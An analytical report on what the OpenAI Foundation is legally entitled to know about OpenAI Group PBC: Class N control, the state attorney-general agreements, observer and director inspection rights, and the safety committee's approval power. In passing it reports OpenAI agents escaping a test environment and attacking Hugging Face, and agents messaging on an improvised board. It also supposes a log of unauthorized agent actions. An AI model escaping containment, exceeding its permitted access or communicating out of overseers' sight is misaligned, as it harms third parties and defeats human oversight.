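# What the OpenAI Foundation is entitled to know about OpenAI Group PBC

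## The two OpenAI entities and the documents that connect them

The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit corporation that develops and sells ChatGPT and the models behind it. The arrangement dates from 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed a restructuring known as the recapitalization. Since then the Foundation has been able to replace the company's directors and, through its board's Safety and Security Committee, to halt the release of a model.

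A controller can act only on what it knows. If the company's staff learn in testing that a model behaves dangerously and nobody tells the Foundation, the Foundation will not use its powers. The Foundation's information rights determine what the company must tell it. These are enforceable entitlements to receive, inspect or ask for information. Managers also tell a controller a good deal out of custom or courtesy, but they are free to stop doing so.

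### The Foundation, the company and Class N stock

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for research at a larger scale, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit had management-level control of that business until the recapitalization, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and advocates who had opposed OpenAI's plans. A board that manages a business has little need for a special right to information about it. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to leave the nonprofit with no more than a minority shareholder's powers, but it dropped that plan after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened. Under the plan that replaced it, the company has its own board, and the Foundation oversees the business from one level above.

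At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a contractual right to more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The Foundation's 26% stake has probably shrunk. The company raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that the stake would be 22.3%, or about $190 billion, if all of that money bought new shares. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026), a tax filing that The New York Times reported in December 2026 put the Foundation's total assets, including its stake, at $167 billion. That total doesn't show what percentage of the company the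 Foundation owns, so 22.3% remains an estimate.

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC through Class N common stock, which only the Foundation holds, and this control does not depend on the size of its equity stake. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) agreed with the Foundation, as long as the Foundation holds this stock, its board alone appoints the company's directors and may also remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give the stock up. The Foundation could therefore sell its whole equity stake and still control the company's board, which troubles Bracy (2026) in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

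The company also needs the Foundation's prior written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of its certificate that states the mission;
- agree to or complete a sale of material assets or a "deemed liquidation event", a category that usually includes mergers;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create new stock with a vote on directors, apart from certain issues of Class B common stock;
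- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

The Foundation's board gets some information when its approval is requested, because it can refuse to sign until it understands the transaction. But these approvals protect the company's constitution and major assets, and none covers the training, testing or release of a model.

Other shareholders have no part in appointing directors, but they can remove them. Not For Private Gain explains that under the company's certificate, a two-thirds shareholder vote can dismiss a director, though the other shareholders cannot dismiss more than one-third of the board in any twelve months. The company had nine directors in September 2026, so the limit would be three. The vote would be hard to win if the Foundation opposed it. If every share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the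 shares the Foundation doesn't own when it holds 26% of the total, and about 86% when it holds 22.3%. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. Not For Private Gain still counts the power as a weakness, because investors could use it against directors they consider too devoted to the mission.

### Three legal terms

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose certificate names a public benefit, which its directors must balance against the stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a letter written before the recapitalization, warned that the directors would not have to put OpenAI's mission first unless the certificate required it. OpenAI Group's certificate now requires this on safety and security issues, where directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of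 work) benefits all of humanity.

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with loyalty and care on someone else's behalf. The Foundation's directors owe this duty to the Foundation, its mission and the public that the mission serves. Nearly all of them also sit on the company's board and owe separate duties in that role, where they consider stockholders' interests except on safety and security issues.

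A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, supervises charities because a charity has no stockholders who can sue when its directors fail it. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere.

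### The documents

Eight documents set the terms between the two entities. In the agreements with the attorneys general, the Foundation is the "NFP" and the company is the "PBC". The Foundation signed the California agreement as OpenAI, Inc. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), in a separate case, treats that as the Foundation's former name, so court and charity records may use either name.

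| Document | Parties | Date | Subject | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | The company | 28 October 2025 | Mission, classes of stock, Class N powers, removal of directors | Yes |
| Bylaws | The company | October 2025 | Working rules for the board and officers | Apparently not; one rule came out at a trial |
| Corporate governance guidelines | The company | Unknown | Board practice | Apparently not |
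| California memorandum | California's attorney general and the Foundation | 27 October 2025 | Conditions on which the state did not object to the recapitalization | Yes |
| Delaware statement (Statement of No Objection) | Delaware's attorney general, on commitments from OpenAI | 28 October 2025 | Largely the same conditions | Yes |
| September 2024 consent | The nonprofit's board, unanimously | 15 September 2024 | Authority of the safety committee | No; one clause appears in the California memorandum |
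| Contract giving the approval right | The Foundation and the company | Unknown | The safety committee's power to approve, and so to block, company actions on safety and security | No |
| Services agreement (Support and Services Agreement) | The Foundation and the company | Unknown | Staff, technology and other resources for the Foundation | No |

The certificate is 30 pages long. Delaware's Division of Corporations approved it at 8:07 a.m. on the day of the recapitalization, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a post on a company-formation agent's blog. Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to it as of September 2026. The certificate is the only document in the table that is public and binds the company directly.

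The California memorandum gives the fullest public account of what the Foundation may learn, but it is an agreement between the state and the Foundation, and the company is not a party to it. If the company withheld a safety report, the state could object that the Foundation had not put in place what it promised, but the Foundation would need another document to enforce its rights against the company. The memorandum mentions such documents several times: "definitive documents" are to spell out the Class N approvals, a contract that the two entities "will enter" is to create the approval right, and the services agreement is to set the terms of access to staff and technology. Apart from the certificate, the documents that give the Foundation rights it could enforce against the company are mostly not public.

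The two state agreements are closely parallel. According to a comparison by Not For Private Gain, paragraphs 2 to 5 of the California memorandum match paragraphs 1 to 4 of the Delaware statement, and paragraphs 7 to 21 match paragraphs 5 to 19. The match is not exact; for example, only California must receive notice before either entity moves its headquarters out of the state.

The missing text matters most for the safety committee. Paragraph 9 of the California memorandum gives the committee the authorities listed in the September 2024 consent but reproduces only one of them, the authority to oversee and review safety and security processes and practices in developing and deploying models. The same paragraph ties the approval right to "current practice prior to the Recapitalization". To know how far the committee's authority extends, an outsider would need to see the consent and know what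 that practice was. In November 2025 and again in September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the consent. It also noted that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the approval contract, including whether it remains in place.

How firmly the Foundation can rely on each document depends partly on who can change it. The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its governance guidelines or end the services agreement. The Foundation can veto a change to the company's bylaws only if the change singles out the Class N holder for harm, so a new bylaw that slowed reporting to every director alike might escape the veto. The September 2024 consent is the Foundation's own, and its board could presumably rewrite it, but the Foundation must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. The attorney general must also receive the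 approval contract and any material amendment to it, so at least one outside body should hold a copy, although the memorandum does not require anyone to publish the contract.

### What has come out since October 2025

One piece of the unpublished material became public in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, when documents from Musk's expert witness, the Columbia law professor David Schizer, described the bylaws of October 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), dismissing the chief executive now takes two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. With eight nonemployee directors in September 2026, that meant six votes. If the Foundation's board loses confidence in the chief executive, it must now persuade the company's directors or replace them,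 and it needs evidence to do either. The trial does not seem to have brought out the September 2024 consent, since Not For Private Gain, which cites the trial transcript, was still asking for it four months later.

A second case, which California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, may produce more. It concerns OpenAI's testing of dangerous models and followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the defendants include the Foundation and the company. That article's account of the complaint covers the incidents and OpenAI's public statements about safety, but mentions none of the unpublished agreements.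 Even so, what the Foundation knew could well become an issue, and both sides would then have reason to put the agreements before the court.

A stock-market listing would probably lead to the most disclosure. A company that registers shares for sale to the public in the United States normally has to file its charter, bylaws and material contracts. OpenAI was reportedly planning an offering for 2027 or sooner, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out 2026 in an interview that ynet's *סם אלטמן* (2026) summarized in Hebrew. So far, no public securities filing appears to contain the missing contracts.

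### Five questions for each right

The documents contain both firm rights and general promises of oversight and access, and their wording can make a weak entitlement sound like a strong one. Five questions help to tell the two apart.

1. Who may ask? The holder could be the Foundation as a corporation, the safety committee, the committee's chair or a single director. A right that belongs to the chair alone is of no use to another director who has doubts.
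2. For what? Papers already prepared for a board meeting are a much narrower thing than test results, internal messages or use of the model itself.
3. When? Some rights operate continuously and others only on request. For a model release, information that arrives after the decision has lost most of its value.
4. Who must answer? The duty could fall on the company, its board or particular managers. If it falls on nobody in particular, a request can go unanswered without anyone having refused it.
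5. What follows a refusal? The Foundation might be able to go to court, make a decision that binds the company, or block an action until the answer comes. Failing those, it can only replace directors.

When a contract is unpublished, outsiders often cannot tell what right to information it gives the Foundation, though that right may be strong. The Foundation's directors should be able to obtain the text and find out.

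The Foundation can get information about the company by several routes, and what it is entitled to know depends on the route. People who serve the Foundation sit on the company's board as directors or attend as observers. The safety committee has an oversight role and an approval right. The services agreement lets the Foundation call on the company's research, models and employees. The Foundation also owns shares, so it can use the inspection rights that Delaware law gives any stockholder.

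## What the Foundation learns through directors and observers

Eleven people sit on the Foundation's board, and nine of them are also directors of the company. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, attend the company's board meetings as observers, so they can listen but not vote. All eleven therefore hear much of what managers tell the company's board, but their rights to hear it differ. The nine shared directors have a right under Delaware's corporation statute. Kolter's right comes from a promise OpenAI made to two attorneys general, while Christiano's position is less certain.

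### The chair's rights under paragraph 10

Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the safety committee. Paragraph 10 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the chair to be a director of the Foundation and forbids him to be a director of the company. In place of a seat on the company's board, it gives him:

- "full observation rights to attend all PBC Board and committee meetings";
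- all information that the company regularly shares with its board;
- any additional information shared with that board about the safety and security of AI and of artificial general intelligence.

Each of these depends on someone else first calling a meeting or sending the board a document. Paragraph 10 does not let the chair ask for a document the board has never received.

If the company's managers send every director a paper on safety evaluations and a sales forecast before each regular meeting, the chair must get both, because his right to regular board information isn't limited to safety.

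Suppose the head of security learns that a model has escaped its test environment and sends the board a one-off memo. The chair must receive the memo even though it isn't a regular report, because it concerns AI safety and went to the board.

The third document is a research team's log of each time an AI agent did something unauthorized. The team's manager reads the log, and nobody sends it further. Paragraph 10 gives the chair no right to see it or to learn that it exists. An early warning can easily stay within a team in this way. Not For Private Gain reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board but did not understand the significance.

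What the chair learns therefore depends on the company's own rules for reporting problems upward. Delaware law somewhat constrains those rules. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, for allegedly having no system to keep the board informed about food safety. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held that officers must also report warning signs to those above them. An AI company's directors would struggle to argue that the behavior of its models matters less to their business than food safety does to an ice cream maker's. But directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, and the lawsuit usually comes after the harm. The duty gives managers a reason to send the log upward, but the chair still can't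 demand it under paragraph 10.

The wording also has smaller gaps. The chair, Kolter, may attend committee meetings, but his right to information covers only what goes to the company's board. If managers send a paper on security failures only to the Audit & Risk Committee, he can hear members discuss it but is not clearly entitled to a copy. A Delaware board can also act without meeting if every director consents in writing. An observer then has no meeting to attend, although he should still get the papers.

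Paragraph 10 sets no deadline for sending the chair anything, and it doesn't say that he may speak, question managers or ask for a follow-up report. Most boards would probably let him do all three as a courtesy. If the company's board stopped allowing this, he would have to rely on the safety committee's own authority.

### Delaware's "PBC directors"

The Delaware Department of Justice describes the chair's right in nearly the same words as California, but refers to information shared with "PBC directors" rather than the "PBC Board". Not For Private Gain pairs the two paragraphs without noting any difference. The department was summarizing the Delaware statement and may not have used its exact wording. However, the same difference appears in another paragraph, which Not For Private Gain quoted in full in 2025. California requires "the PBC Board" to consider only the mission on safety issues,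 while Delaware puts that duty on "the PBC directors". The Delaware paragraph later uses "PBC Board" as well, so its drafters were using both terms.

The difference matters when managers share information with some directors but not with the whole board. If the company's security chief phones three directors about a breach, a lawyer for the company could argue that nothing has been shared with the board, because a board is a collective body. That argument is harder to make under the Delaware wording, which refers to directors.

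Read literally, the Delaware wording is too broad. Sam Altman is a director as well as chief executive, so the chair would be entitled to every safety email he receives. A court would probably limit the right to what directors receive as directors. Even then, the Delaware wording covers briefings that the California wording may miss, so a chair who asks for one should cite it.

The summary is also broader on subject matter. California's extra category covers the safety and security "of AI" and of artificial general intelligence, while Delaware's covers "safety and security" with no qualifier. A one-off report to the board about a theft of customer records might therefore fall under Delaware's category but not California's.

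### Employee safety disclosures under SB 53

California law requires the company to give its directors one kind of safety information. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to run an internal process through which certain employees can report dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, the developer must share those reports, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors.

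Neither SB 53 nor the memorandum connects these disclosures to the safety committee's chair. But the company must share them every quarter, which counts as sharing them regularly, so paragraph 10 should bring them to Kolter. They would usually also qualify as additional safety information. The Delaware wording fits best because it, like SB 53, refers to "directors". This matters because the company must not rely on the quarterly duty to show a disclosure to a director whom the disclosure accuses of wrongdoing. If an employee accused one of the nine directors, the other eight would receive the disclosure. The company might then argue that it had not gone to the board, but it would plainly have gone to directors.

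The route is narrow. SB 53 protects disclosures by employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must believe in good faith that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act limits that term to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most entries in a research team's log would not meet that threshold, and one that did would reach the directors only if an employee decided to report it. The report could then take up to three months to reach them, by which time the company might have released the model.

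### How an observer differs from a director

Delaware's corporation statute regulates directors closely but has no provision on board observers. An observer usually has only the rights that a contract gives.

| | Director of the company | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Yes | No |
| Fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders | Yes | None from the role itself |
| Access to company records | Statutory right to inspect | Whatever the contract provides |
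| Legal advice given to the board | Presumed entitled to see it | Company may want to withhold it |
| Who can end the role | The Foundation, or other stockholders within limits | Depends on the contract |

In Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals (2019), investors wanted to hold two board observers liable under securities law as people who performed functions similar to a director's. The federal appeals court for the region that includes Delaware refused because the observers could not vote, stockholders could not vote them out, and their loyalties lay with the firm that had placed them on the board.

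That last feature suits the Foundation because Kolter owes his duty to it and, unlike the shared directors, has no competing duty to investors on questions outside safety and security. But he is easier to exclude than a director. Investors' contracts with start-ups commonly let the company exclude an observer or withhold papers to protect trade secrets, avoid a conflict of interest or preserve legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential. The model agreement published by the National Venture Capital Association, an American trade group, includes such a clause.

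Privilege is the most likely ground for a dispute. A company can lose it by sharing a lawyer's advice with an outsider, and an observer may count as one. After a serious incident, companies often have lawyers direct the investigation, so the document that best explains what went wrong may be privileged. OpenAI Group's lawyers could then advise the board to exclude Kolter from the most informative part of the meeting. Delaware's rules of evidence protect some communications between parties with a common legal interest, so OpenAI Group and the Foundation could reduce the risk by agreeing in writing that they share one in such matters. No such agreement is public.

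Paragraph 10 gives "full" observation rights at "all" meetings, with no exceptions for privilege, conflicts or closed sessions. If the company has an observer agreement with the usual exclusions, Kolter has less access than California was promised. The state could object, but Kolter would first need to find out that the company had held a closed session, and paragraph 10 doesn't require anyone to tell him.

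### What a shared director can inspect

A director of the company can get the incident log. Section 220(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets any director examine the corporation's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their position. If the company refuses, the director can sue in the Court of Chancery. The company then has to prove that the purpose is improper, whereas a stockholder asking for records would have to justify the request.

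The leading modern case is Kalisman v. Friedman (2013). Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founding member of its largest stockholder. The other directors kept him out of discussions about a recapitalization and then claimed privilege over the legal advice they received. The Court of Chancery held that a director's right to information is nearly unlimited and extends to legal advice given to the board while the director is in office, because the directors are joint clients of the board's lawyers.

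The court recognized three limits on a director's access. The parties can agree in advance to restrict it. The board can openly form a special committee, which may hire its own lawyers and keep their advice to itself. And once a director and the company are clearly adversaries, the director can no longer expect to share the board's lawyers.

Later decisions applied this to controlling stockholders and managers. In the 2018 CBS litigation, the court let directors affiliated with the controlling stockholder see advice from the company's lawyers, but not advice to a special committee. In the 2020 WeWork litigation, it held that managers could not withhold the company's privileged information from a committee of its board. The WeWork ruling matters here because managers are the people most likely to withhold a bad test result. They work for the board, and Delaware law gives them no right to decide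 what the board may see.

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the records that stockholders can normally inspect by adding a definition of "books and records" to section 220. The change seems unlikely to limit directors. The older cases base a director's right on the need for information to do the job, and a definition aimed at stockholders' requests does not change that. A company resisting a director might still argue that the definition applies, because it appears at the start of the section and the director's right uses the same phrase.

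Two practical limits are more serious. Litigation under section 220 is fast for a court case, but it still takes weeks or months, and a company may need only days to release a model. A director must also know enough to ask, and is unlikely to demand an incident log without some reason to think one exists.

Kolter and Christiano cannot use section 220(d) to inspect the company's records, because neither is a director of the company. They are the only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who have no duties to the company's investors, and they have the weakest legal access to its records.

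### Passing the information to the Foundation

A shared director who obtains the log learns its contents as a director of the company. The Foundation benefits only if the director is allowed to share those contents with it or use them as a member of its board.

Delaware courts have usually allowed a director to share what he learns with the stockholder who put him on the board. A standard authority for this is Kortum v. Webasto Sunroofs (2000), in which the German firm Webasto AG, which held half the shares of a sunroof maker, and its representative on the board both sought records. The court in Kalisman stated more generally that when everyone understands that a director represents a stockholder, that stockholder is generally entitled to the same information. In Hyde Park Venture Partners v. FairXchange (2023), the court applied the rule to privileged material and refused to let a company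 withhold it from the fund whose partner had sat on the board.

Icahn Partners v. deSouza (2024) shows the limits of the rule. Andrew Teno, who worked for the investor Carl Icahn, was elected to the board of Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, after Icahn nominated him. He passed privileged information to Icahn's funds, which used it in a lawsuit. The court struck the material out, explaining that a director may share such information with a stockholder that used a contract or its own voting power to put the director on the board, or with a stockholder that the director controls or serves as a fiduciary. Teno met neither test, because Illumina's stockholders as a whole had elected him and he was only an employee of Icahn's firm.

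The company's shared directors meet both conditions, because the Foundation used its Class N stock to appoint them and each is also a fiduciary of the Foundation. Few stockholders could make a better case for receiving what their directors know. The company could weaken that case through a confidentiality rule in its unpublished bylaws or governance guidelines, because under Kalisman the parties can restrict access by agreement.

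Separate limits apply to how directors use the information. In Weinberger v. UOP (1983), two directors of UOP also worked for Signal, its majority stockholder. They used UOP's information to prepare a study of what Signal could afford to pay for the remaining shares, and did not show it to UOP's other directors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was unfair to UOP's minority stockholders, and said that people who sit on two boards owe each company undiluted loyalty.

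The same problem could arise if the Foundation bargained with the company over money or staff. Suppose a director who sits on both boards knew from confidential budgets how many engineers the company could spare, and used that number to press the Foundation's claim under the services agreement. The company's other stockholders could complain that one of the company's directors was working against them.

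On safety, however, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which the Foundation shares. A shared director who tells the Foundation that a model failed a test is therefore serving the company's interest as the certificate defines it. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on this arrangement, but the director does not seem to be breaching any duty.

A shared director who kept quiet would face more legal risk. Directors may not mislead their own board by staying silent about something important to its decision. In Mills Acquisition v. Macmillan (1989), Delaware's Supreme Court treated an executive's silence about a tip to a favored bidder as a fraud on the board. If the Foundation's board were considering whether to intervene over a model, a shared director who knew of a serious failure and said nothing could be in breach of duty to the Foundation. Kolter and Christiano can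 therefore put a direct question to their nine colleagues at a Foundation meeting, and the colleagues can't safely leave out part of the truth when they answer.

### The dispute over shared directors

OpenAI says it put the same people on both boards to advance the mission and commercial success together and to avoid "fragmented governance". As a result, nine of the Foundation's directors routinely receive the company's board papers and can inspect anything else. A Foundation board with no company directors on it would know only what the company sent it, and might learn about an incident after the company's board had already settled on a response.

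Critics object that the same people oversee themselves. If the company's board hears that a round of testing has gone wrong and lets it continue, the Foundation's board may later have to decide whether that was acceptable, and nine of its eleven members will be judging their own decision. Those nine will also have little reason to request records for the Foundation that they failed to request for the company.

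Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that if the shared directors proved loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors would be effectively meaningless and would mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" on the day of the recapitalization, saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

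Later testimony weakens Weissman's claim. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the safety committee had twice formally asked to delay a model and had met no pushback. But Kolter is the one person the states required to stay off the company's board, so his record is little evidence of how the shared directors would behave.

Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Asked at the same trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he answered that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a grantmaking organization. The question was about research, so his answer shouldn't be read as a full account of the Foundation's role. Still, it is an odd answer, because the nonprofit board he chairs has a committee that can halt a release.

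Several of the shared directors also have business ties to the company. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial firm BNY, would join both boards. Not For Private Gain notes that both firms are OpenAI customers large enough to be profiled on OpenAI's website. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the recapitalization, Taylor's company, Sierra, is an OpenAI partner, and the director Adam D'Angelo holds shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Several people with the legal right to investigate the company therefore have some financial interest in its growth, though this doesn't prove that anyone withheld information or failed to ask for it.

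The states' main remedy is training. Paragraph 21 of the California memorandum requires shared directors to attend a yearly session on their duties to each board. The company's Chief Compliance Officer and outside counsel provide it, so a company employee helps teach the Foundation's directors how to put the mission ahead of other interests. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers, and OpenAI has not said. In October 2025 a deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, part of the for-profit business, signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. A Foundation director who wants to know whether the company may refuse a request needs advice from a lawyer who doesn't also work for the company.

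### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and the safety committee and serve as a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards as a director, which conflicts with the announcement and appears to be a mistake.

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later joined the federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at roughly 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and wrote that the industry,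 including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He is well placed to know which test results to ask for, but he can't easily check them against the government's because he has agreed to recuse himself at the Center from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

The appointment came seven weeks before a deadline in the California memorandum. Paragraph 14 says that within a year of the recapitalization "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the safety committee's chair, will serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano was not a director when the parties signed the memorandum. If "current" means at the time of signing, one of the seven people who then sat on both boards had to leave the company's board, and none did.

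OpenAI's description of its structure supports that reading, because it said a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which a newcomer could not do. But "current" can also mean current at the deadline, in which case Christiano qualifies. The Delaware Department of Justice omitted "current" when it described the matching commitment as a requirement for at least two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board. The critics also read it this way. In 2025 Not For Private Gain urged OpenAI to meet the requirement by appointing a new director with relevant expertise, and *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met it, though "just barely".

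The second reading is better because paragraph 14 is meant to give the Foundation another director who owes no duties to the company's investors, and Christiano is such a director. Under the stricter reading, one of the seven would also have stepped down from the company's board, and three of the Foundation's eleven directors would now be free of those duties.

Paragraph 10 does not apply to Christiano, because it gives its rights to "the Chair of the SSC" and he is an ordinary member of the committee. Paragraph 14 does not cover observing the company's board. His observer seat comes from OpenAI's published description of its structure, which promised one to the second director, and from the announcement of his appointment. Neither specifies what papers he will receive or whether the company may ask him to leave a meeting. Unless an unpublished contract gives him more rights, he attends by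 courtesy, and the company could give him less than it must give Kolter.

Christiano has two ways around this. First, Kolter can share with him what he receives under paragraph 10. The paragraph doesn't forbid this, and sharing documents within the committee that oversees safety is an obvious use of them, although a confidentiality agreement could restrict it. Second, Christiano is a director of the Foundation, itself a Delaware corporation, so section 220(d) lets him inspect the Foundation's own records. Once Kolter has filed a company document with the safety committee, Christiano should be able to demand it from the Foundation.

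Both routes depend on Kolter having received the document first. The Foundation could fix this with a short observer agreement that gives Christiano the same rights as the chair, including notice of closed sessions and copies of committee papers. The two attorneys general would have no reason to object, and the company's response would help show how willing it is to share information with the Foundation.

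## What the safety committee can require the company to show it

As an observer, Kolter can hear what the company's board hears. The committee he chairs is in a stronger position because it can stop the company from releasing a model. No published agreement gives the committee a general right to demand documents, but when the company needs its approval, the committee can withhold it until managers answer its questions.

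This works best for a planned release, because managers want an answer by a certain date. It is weaker for training, testing and internal use, where the company may never have to ask the committee for anything.

### How the committee became independent of management

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise it on critical safety decisions. Its members included Altman and several senior employees, such as the chief scientist and the head of security, so managers were helping to oversee their own work.

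In September 2024 they left the committee and Kolter became its chair. Its other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. The Decoder reported that the committee would become an independent supervisory body and that senior managers would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. In its announcement, OpenAI also promised the committee regular reports on technical assessments of models and on monitoring after release.

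In the recapitalization a year later, the two attorneys general made sure the committee stayed in the Foundation. The Delaware Department of Justice called it a "critical decision maker" on safety for the whole enterprise. If the committee had moved to the company, its members would have owed their duties to the company and its stockholders, and the company's board could have changed the committee's powers.

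### What paragraphs 8, 9 and 11 provide

Paragraph 9 of the California Attorney General's memorandum gives the committee authority to oversee and review safety and security "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. Development includes training and testing, so the committee may examine how the company does both. Whether members are entitled to the results for a particular model is less clear. The company could describe its testing procedure and argue that this description covers the "process". The committee could reply that nobody can review a practice without seeing what it produced, which seems the better argument. Audit committees usually avoid this dispute because their charters expressly give them access to records and staff. The September 2024 consent may contain a similar clause.

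The same paragraph requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. The word "effective" strengthens the committee's case for getting information, because a right to approve a launch would not be very effective if managers sent the committee a one-page summary an hour beforehand.

The approval right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", which may help the company. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee's work as oversight of major model releases. If the earlier practice went no further, the company could argue that the right covers only major releases.

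Paragraph 11 lets the committee require mitigation measures, up to and including halting a release. The committee can do this on its own initiative, even when the company's risk thresholds would permit the release, so managers can't end a discussion by pointing out that the model passed its tests. A member may reasonably ask about a danger that the tests don't measure, because the committee could halt the release over it.

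The committee might also use paragraph 11 to obtain future information. For example, it could allow a release on condition that the company monitors misuse and sends the committee the figures every week. The memorandum doesn't define "mitigation measures", but monitoring is a common one, and the committee can't judge whether it works without seeing the results.

Paragraph 8 affects how the company may respond to a request by applying the mission-only rule in the company's certificate to "all actions and decisions" that committee members take in that role. If the committee asks for test data that will take two weeks to prepare, and a launch has to wait, the company's board may not consider the lost revenue when it decides how to respond. The rule binds the directors rather than the managers who hold the data, and it doesn't entitle the committee to see anything. But it rules out the most likely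 reason for refusing, so the company would need one that serves the mission, such as the danger of circulating instructions for a cyberattack.

### How the committee can use its approval right

Suppose the company wants to release a model in ten days, and the committee asks for the research team's log of unauthorized actions by AI agents. As an observer, Kolter can't demand the log if it never went to the company's board. But if the release needs the committee's approval, managers must produce the log, persuade the committee that it doesn't need it, or postpone the launch. If they released the model without approval, the company would breach its contract with the Foundation, assuming the contract contains what California was promised.

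Delaware law also gives the members a reason to insist, because it expects directors to inform themselves of the important facts reasonably available before they decide. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), the state's Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, had breached this duty when they approved a merger after a two-hour meeting without a study of the company's value. A committee member can therefore tell managers that she isn't free to approve a model on a summary alone. However, directors may normally rely in good faith on what officers report to them, so a member who accepts the summary is unlikely to be liable.

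Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026 is the best evidence that the approach works. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests for a delay. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes a longer passage from the transcript (vol. 11, pp. 2169–70), in which Kolter said that the committee had on many occasions "inquired about information or asked for more data prior to final review", and that this had also delayed the model.

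The committee's questions have delayed releases more often than its formal requests have. Managers apparently waited for the committee to get its answers, though they could have tried to go ahead without it. Kolter's mention of a "final review" also indicates that the committee reviews models before release.

The published testimony doesn't identify the models or give the dates and lengths of the delays. It also leaves out what the committee asked for and whether it received all of it. The committee had been independent for 20 months by then, the first 13 of them before the recapitalization, so some or all of the delays may predate the contract that now secures the approval right. Kolter also spoke of requesting delays, although a committee with an approval right can refuse approval. He may have meant that the committee refused politely, or that it asks and managers decide.

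Kolter's statement that there was no pushback is also hard to interpret. Managers may respect the committee, or the committee may never have asked for anything they badly wanted to withhold. As a defendant, OpenAI benefited from evidence that its nonprofit had real power. Still, there is little reason to doubt that the delays happened, because Kolter was under oath and his testimony could presumably be checked against the committee's records. But the delays were to releases, and they aren't evidence of whether the committee can get information about a model still in training.

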